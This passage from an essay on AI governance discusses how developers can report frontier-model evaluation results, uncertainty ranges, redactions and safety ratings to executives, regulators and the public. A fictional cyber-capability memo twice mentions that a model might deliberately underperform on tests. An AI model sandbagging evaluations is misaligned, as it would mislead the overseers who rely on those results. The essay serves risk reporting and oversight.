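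Both conclusions would be wrong, because the ceiling is a limit of the test. How close a model's score comes to that ceiling can also depend on the setup. The organization that runs ARC-AGI-3 recorded 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra with its standard software and 99.9% with software adapted to the provider's model, according to EconoTimes (2026). A chart would show plenty of room for improvement with the first score and almost none with the second.

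Models that lead the rankings can still fall short at ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that top Epoch's capability index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

METR's chart has no 100% line, so saturation appears as wider intervals instead of a flattening trend. Readers who look only at the points could miss it. METR could shade the region where its tasks no longer give reliable estimates. It could also start a new series when it changes the tasks, because a jump between two points could otherwise reflect a different test as well as a better model.

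## Reports for executives, regulators and the public

The fictional model's developer has to report one test result to several kinds of readers. Its executives must choose between releasing the model and waiting, a regulator must decide whether to believe the company, and most other people want to know whether to worry. These readers need different documents, but the documents have to agree with each other. This doesn't always happen. Anthropic's public risk report in August was more definite about the pace of AI research than the private version.

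### Who decides inside a company

Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or a designee decides whether to deploy a model, after receiving a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group. According to the OpenAI Foundation, a board committee oversees safety practices across the company and can delay a release until the company has addressed safety concerns. Anthropic's 2025 policy gave the final say to its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer. Under Google's 2025 framework, response plans for models that reached an alert threshold went to internal councils for approval.

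Many companies are vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed 12 companies' published policies and found it unclear who has the final decision or a veto. Anthropic scored 75% on having a dedicated executive risk officer, while the median company scored 0%. Seven of the 12 scored 0% on involving internal auditors. A warning is easy to ignore if no specific person has to respond to it, so an internal risk report should name the person who will decide.

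The information that reaches executives also depends on who prepares it. OpenAI's first framework, in 2023, set up a Preparedness team alongside the advisory group, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. OpenAI broke up that team in July 2026 and gave its work to senior staff in other teams, with separate owners for biological and cyber risk. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports that no single team now has a complete view of the risks. The specialists may know their subjects better, but an executive who gets their reports separately may not notice when one specialist rates a risk "low" and another would rate the same level of risk "moderate".

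Executives also need some of this information before a model is finished, because a report written for the release would come too late to inform a decision about whether to continue training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards).

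A status dashboard would tell the fictional developer's executives that testing had finished. They also need to know what the tests found, what the company has done about it, and whether more testing would help. A memo could read:

> We think there is about an 11% chance that the model is over our alert threshold for breaking into software. We take precautions at 5%, so we are treating it as over the threshold. The model passed 62 of 100 test tasks, and the threshold is 75. Its true pass rate with the current tools and instructions is probably between 48% and 76%. We think there is a one in four chance that better tools and instructions would raise the score to about 70%, and the 11% takes this into account. Neither the range nor the 11% covers the possibility that the model failed tasks on purpose. We have blocked the most dangerous requests and limited access to the model. Two more weeks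 of testing, with better tools and 100 tasks from 100 different programs, could change our conclusion. We will recommend lifting the precautions if the model passes 67 or fewer, keeping them if it passes 68 to 74, and delaying the release for a full assessment if it passes 75 or more. We need a decision today on whether to release with precautions or wait for these tests.

The developer can calculate the cutoff of 67 in advance. With 100 independent tasks, the standard error at that score would be about 4.7 points. The threshold would then be 1.7 standard errors away, and the chance of being over it would be about 4%. At 68, the chance would be nearly 7%, above the developer's limit. If the model's true pass rate is 62% even with better tools, it has about an 87% chance of scoring 67 or lower, so waiting would probably settle the question.

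The graphic below the memo is a horizontal scale from 0% to 100%. A solid dot marks 62%, with a thin line from 48% to 76%, and a vertical line at 75% is labeled "alert threshold". Underneath, a hollow dot at 70%, with a line from 57% to 83%, is labeled "if better tools help (1 in 4 chance)".

### What regulators can require

Developers of general-purpose AI models that pose systemic risks can show that they comply with their duties under the EU's AI Act by signing the code of practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a model report before they put a model on the market, according to the law firm BCLP. They must also update the report as risks change, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

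Under the code, a company's risk tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. The company must also leave a safety margin for errors such as weak elicitation, for improvements in the model after testing, and for safeguards that work less well than expected. In the report, it must justify accepting the remaining risk and describe the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate that justification. It must explain how it decided to go ahead and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

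The requirement to describe when the justification would fail is especially useful because a regulator then knows what to watch for after release. The safety margin is harder to check because the code doesn't set a required size, so one company could leave 2 percentage points and another 20. The starting point may also be unclear. Stelling and colleagues scored all 12 companies below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because the companies used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

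California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to TensorFeed. Those developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment that includes the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using models internally. A company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. The law doesn't require companies to express risk as a probability or a range.

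SB 53 also defines catastrophe, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a much higher threshold for severe harm, such as thousands of deaths. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit the California law and the EU code. The document acknowledges that its definition of catastrophic risk may differ from the one in the Preparedness Framework. An attack that killed 200 people would meet California's definition but fall below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, so a regulator who reads that a "catastrophic" risk is low should ask which definition the company used.

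Federal arrangements are less settled. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly imposes no licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the government used export controls that month to make Anthropic temporarily withdraw two models. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that officials would not disclose details of the framework, so outsiders can't tell what companies report under it. Separately, companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent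 evaluators* (2026).

### Explaining what was withheld

Anthropic has given a team from METR access similar to an employee's, but METR can't publish everything it learns. Anthropic argues that some of the information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. An evaluator can at least publish a redaction statement that explains what the company removed and how much the conclusions depend on it.

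In METR's November assessment of AI research at Anthropic, Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the removed material. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence behind them, saying it could accelerate other developers. A table in the assessment lists the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss, so readers can see which conclusions they have to take on trust.

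A short assurance that nothing important is missing is much less informative. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated at the start that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Further down, METR explained that it had noted redactions only when it considered them highly relevant. Any company could also have withdrawn silently before approving the release of its information. METR had sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR deserves credit for disclosing all this, but someone who read only the opening statement would have missed it.

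A report can also have no redactions and still be impossible to check. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February report contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on, but relied substantially on non-public evidence. A specific list of what was withheld is more helpful. When asked about METR's GPT-5 evaluation, Sato, who works at METR, listed the material it had removed, including details of a checklist and some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and confirmed that none of it had affected the conclusions.

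Cotra thinks evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that readers can form their own views instead of relying on the evaluator's judgment. This would also make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator. Cotra accepts that some redactions are unavoidable, which raises the question of who should be allowed to see the removed material.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic in November for an unredacted copy of METR's assessment. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on December 4, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026), in a reply with the same title, asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

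Byrne has the better argument, because the risk of helping competitors is a reason not to publish the material but a much weaker reason to keep it from a committee that will protect it. Under the EU code, the AI Office already receives model reports without redactions unless national security law requires redactions. SB 53 lets companies redact what they publish, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can and keep the full version for five years.

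For a regulator, the fictional model's developer could summarize its result on one page and attach the evidence:

| Item | Wording |
|---|---|
| Finding | We are treating the model as over our alert threshold for breaking into software. We estimate an 11% chance that it is over. |
| Threshold | A 75% pass rate, which we set before testing. We take precautions when the chance of being over it is 5% or more. |
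| Range | The model passed 62 of 100 tasks. The 90% interval is 48% to 76%, allowing for similarities between tasks built from the same program. If we also allow for better tools, it is 49% to 79%. |
| What the range omits | Deliberate underperformance, and differences between our tasks and real networks. We tested without safeguards, so this is not an estimate of residual risk. |
| Action taken | We have blocked the most dangerous requests and limited access. Annex B has our tests of these measures. |
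| What would change the conclusion | A score of 67 or lower on 100 tasks from new programs, with better tools, would lead us to lift the precautions. A score of 75 or higher would lead us to delay release. |
| What we withheld | The public version omits the tasks, which could help attackers. Your staff can inspect them at our office. |

The graphic is a cumulative probability curve. It reaches 89% at the company's threshold, a pass rate of 75%, which leaves an 11% chance that the pass rate exceeds it. A regulator who thinks the company should have set the threshold at 70% can use the same curve to see that the chance of exceeding it would be about 25%.

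### Summaries and grades for the public

Members of the public mostly learn about AI risk from short company summaries, news stories and outside ratings. A rating is useful because its author has no product to sell and has applied the same criteria to several companies. But it combines many judgments into one grade, and readers may not realize what the grade measures.

Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 companies' policies on 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. The scores measure what each company has committed to on paper, compared with a standard based on industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A reader might wrongly take 34% to mean that Anthropic's models are 34% safe, or that the company failed a test that others could pass. A company that adopted every leading practice found among the 12 would still score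 only 54%. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company's practice may differ from its documents, that they assessed whether commitments exist and not how good they are, and that the scoring involves subjective judgment.

The standard also comes largely from an earlier proposal. Campos and Papadatos co-wrote that proposal and helped write the ratings. This overlap doesn't make the ratings wrong, and outsiders can challenge them because the appendix gives quotes and reasoning for all 780 scores. But a company with a different and equally sensible approach to risk could score badly.

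The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, gives companies letter grades in its AI Safety Index, which covers 33 indicators in six areas and looks well beyond written policies. Anthropic got the highest grade in the summer 2025 edition, a C+. Most Americans would see 34% as a clear fail and a C+ as slightly above average, but Anthropic ranked first with both marks, so the ranking is probably more informative than either mark.

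An overall score can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose two companies each score 25% across four equally weighted areas. One gets 25% in every area, while the other gets 70% for governance and 10% for each of the other three, including safeguards. A customer worried about misuse should care about the difference, but can't see it in the total.

Ratings also go out of date. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compares eight companies' policies with the EU code, using version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic is now on version 3.4, which has different commitments about pausing. A published grade should therefore give the date and version of the document it covers. It should also show the lowest score in any area alongside the total.

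For its own public summary, the fictional developer could write:

> We are limiting how far our new model can help people break into computer systems. It is probably not skilled enough at this to worry us, but we think there is an 11 in 100 chance that it is. In our tests, the model completed 62 of 100 practice break-ins, and our level for concern is 75. Its real success rate is probably between 48% and 76%, though people with better tools than ours might succeed more often. We have blocked the most dangerous requests and limited who can use the model. You do not need to do anything. We are testing the model again and will update this page by March 15. If it scores well below 75, we will relax the limits.

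A grid beside the text shows 100 dots, 11 black and the rest gray, with the caption "We think the chance that the model is over our threshold is 11 in 100." People who run computer networks need a separate notice because they have steps to take.

### One line, one page, then the evidence

Each of these displays starts with the finding so that readers can stop early without missing the main point. Layered reports follow the same idea, giving a one-line finding, then a page of explanation, then the evidence. Stelling and colleagues include a short guide to where readers can find a summary, the main results or information on a particular company.

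The first line is the hardest to write, because many people will read nothing else. METR did it well in its review of Anthropic's risk report, stating in one sentence at the top that it agreed the risk was low but had doubts about the early-warning threshold. If METR had moved the doubts to page ten, many readers would have thought it simply agreed with Anthropic.

Numbers can also change their meaning as they move between layers. METR's November assessment contained three different ranges for how fast Anthropic's models were improving compared with the earlier rate, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports:

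| Range | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 1.5 to 2.8 times | The 95% confidence interval for the growth of Anthropic's capability index |
| 1.1 to 2.9 times | Results when METR analyzed the index in other ways |
| About 1.3 to 3 times | Values for the overall pace that would not surprise METR |

Mowshowitz summarized the last of these as a "CI", the usual abbreviation for confidence interval. METR had reached it by judgment, based partly on evidence that readers couldn't see. The numbers in the summary were right, but readers would have thought METR had calculated them from data. To prevent this misreading, an evaluator can attach a few words, such as "in our judgment", to a range wherever it appears.

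### Which choices have experimental support

Some of the design choices in the fictional developer's displays are based on experiments with weather, polls and bus times rather than AI, and others are based only on judgment.

| Choice | Basis |
|---|---|
| Giving a probability next to the action | Experiment in which students decided when to salt roads |
| Putting numbers in the same sentence as words for likelihood | Experiments with climate and intelligence phrases |
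| Giving a numerical range instead of "some uncertainty" | Trust experiments with news-style figures |
| Removing the solid bar from the executives' graphic | Experiments with polls and forecasts; using a dot instead is a judgment |
| A rising curve for regulators | Experiment with bus riders |
| A grid of dots for the public | Weak: similar grids barely improved on plain text in a lottery experiment |
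| A 90% interval | Arithmetic, to match the 5% cutoff |
| Leading with 11%, not the 6% that ignores better tools | Judgment |
| Listing what the range omits | Judgment, in line with UK government advice |
| Stating what would change the conclusion | Judgment; the EU code requires something similar |
| Avoiding red in the public graphic | Judgment, based on a standard for emergency colors |

The riskiest of these judgments is probably the 11%, because it depends on a guess about how much better tools would help.

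### Testing a display before using it

A company can find out whether its readers understand a display by asking them. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, propose a similar check for people who approve the use of advanced AI. They worry that safety documents, especially ones written by AI, can look coherent even if nobody properly understands them. Under their proposal, decision makers would show that they can explain the safety argument, reason with it, use it to make predictions, challenge it and revise it. They would also list anything they don't understand and say whether it matters.

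Barrett and colleagues worked through this method for a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write its code. They designed tests of the decision maker's understanding but have not yet tried them, so it isn't known whether someone who passes would make better decisions.

A simpler test would suit the fictional developer's memo. Readers look at it for as long as they normally would, then put it away and explain in their own words how likely the model is to be over the threshold, what the company has already done, and what the range leaves out. Next they choose between lifting the precautions, releasing the model with them, and waiting. The developer writes the scoring rules beforehand so that it can't justify accepting vague answers later.

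Readers' wrong answers are often more useful than their total score. Some readers will probably misread a 62% pass rate as a 62% chance that the model is dangerous, because 62 is the most prominent number in the graphic. If several people make this mistake, the developer should move the number or explain it differently.

The test needs at least two versions of the memo, one reporting an 11% chance that the model is over the threshold and one reporting a 1% chance. Given the developer's 5% cutoff, readers should keep the precautions in the first case but not in the second. A display that frightens everyone would do well on the first version and badly on the second. If the developer tested only the first version, it might wrongly conclude that frightened readers had understood the memo.

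The number of participants a trial needs depends on its purpose. If one reader in five makes a particular mistake, a trial with 12 people has about a 93% chance of revealing it. Comparing two displays takes many more people, about 170 for each display to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 50% to 65% correct. Few developers could recruit that many board members or regulators, so a developer could run the large comparison with the public and the small trial with officials and executives.

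### Whether hedged reports delay action

Some people worry that admitting uncertainty gives decision makers an excuse to wait. An executive who reads an estimate of 11% may ask for a firmer number before approving expensive precautions, and a company that dislikes the precautions can keep postponing them by investigating more caveats.

The experiments give this worry some support. Numerical probabilities made national security professionals more open to gathering further information, which takes time, but also more cautious about risky actions.

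METR's November assessment shows that a heavily qualified finding can still get a quick response. METR described its estimate as highly uncertain, but according to Mowshowitz, many people began to expect advanced AI sooner because of it. Within about three weeks, Byrne was asking for the full evidence. However, changing a forecast or writing a letter is much easier than delaying a product.

A company doesn't have to wait for certainty before taking precautions. OpenAI restricted Astra in August while it was still working out whether the model had reached the Critical tier. The 5% cutoff for the fictional model is based on treating a missed crossing as 19 times as bad as needless precautions. With an 11% chance that the model is over the threshold, the expected harm from waiting for a clearer answer is therefore more than twice the expected harm from taking precautions now.

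The worry is justified when a report lists every doubt and recommends nothing. Authors can put the recommended action in the first sentence and move caveats that wouldn't affect the decision to the evidence at the back. They should also state what will happen if nobody decides. The fictional developer's memo needs only one more line to do this: "If you do not decide today, the precautions stay and we will not release the model."
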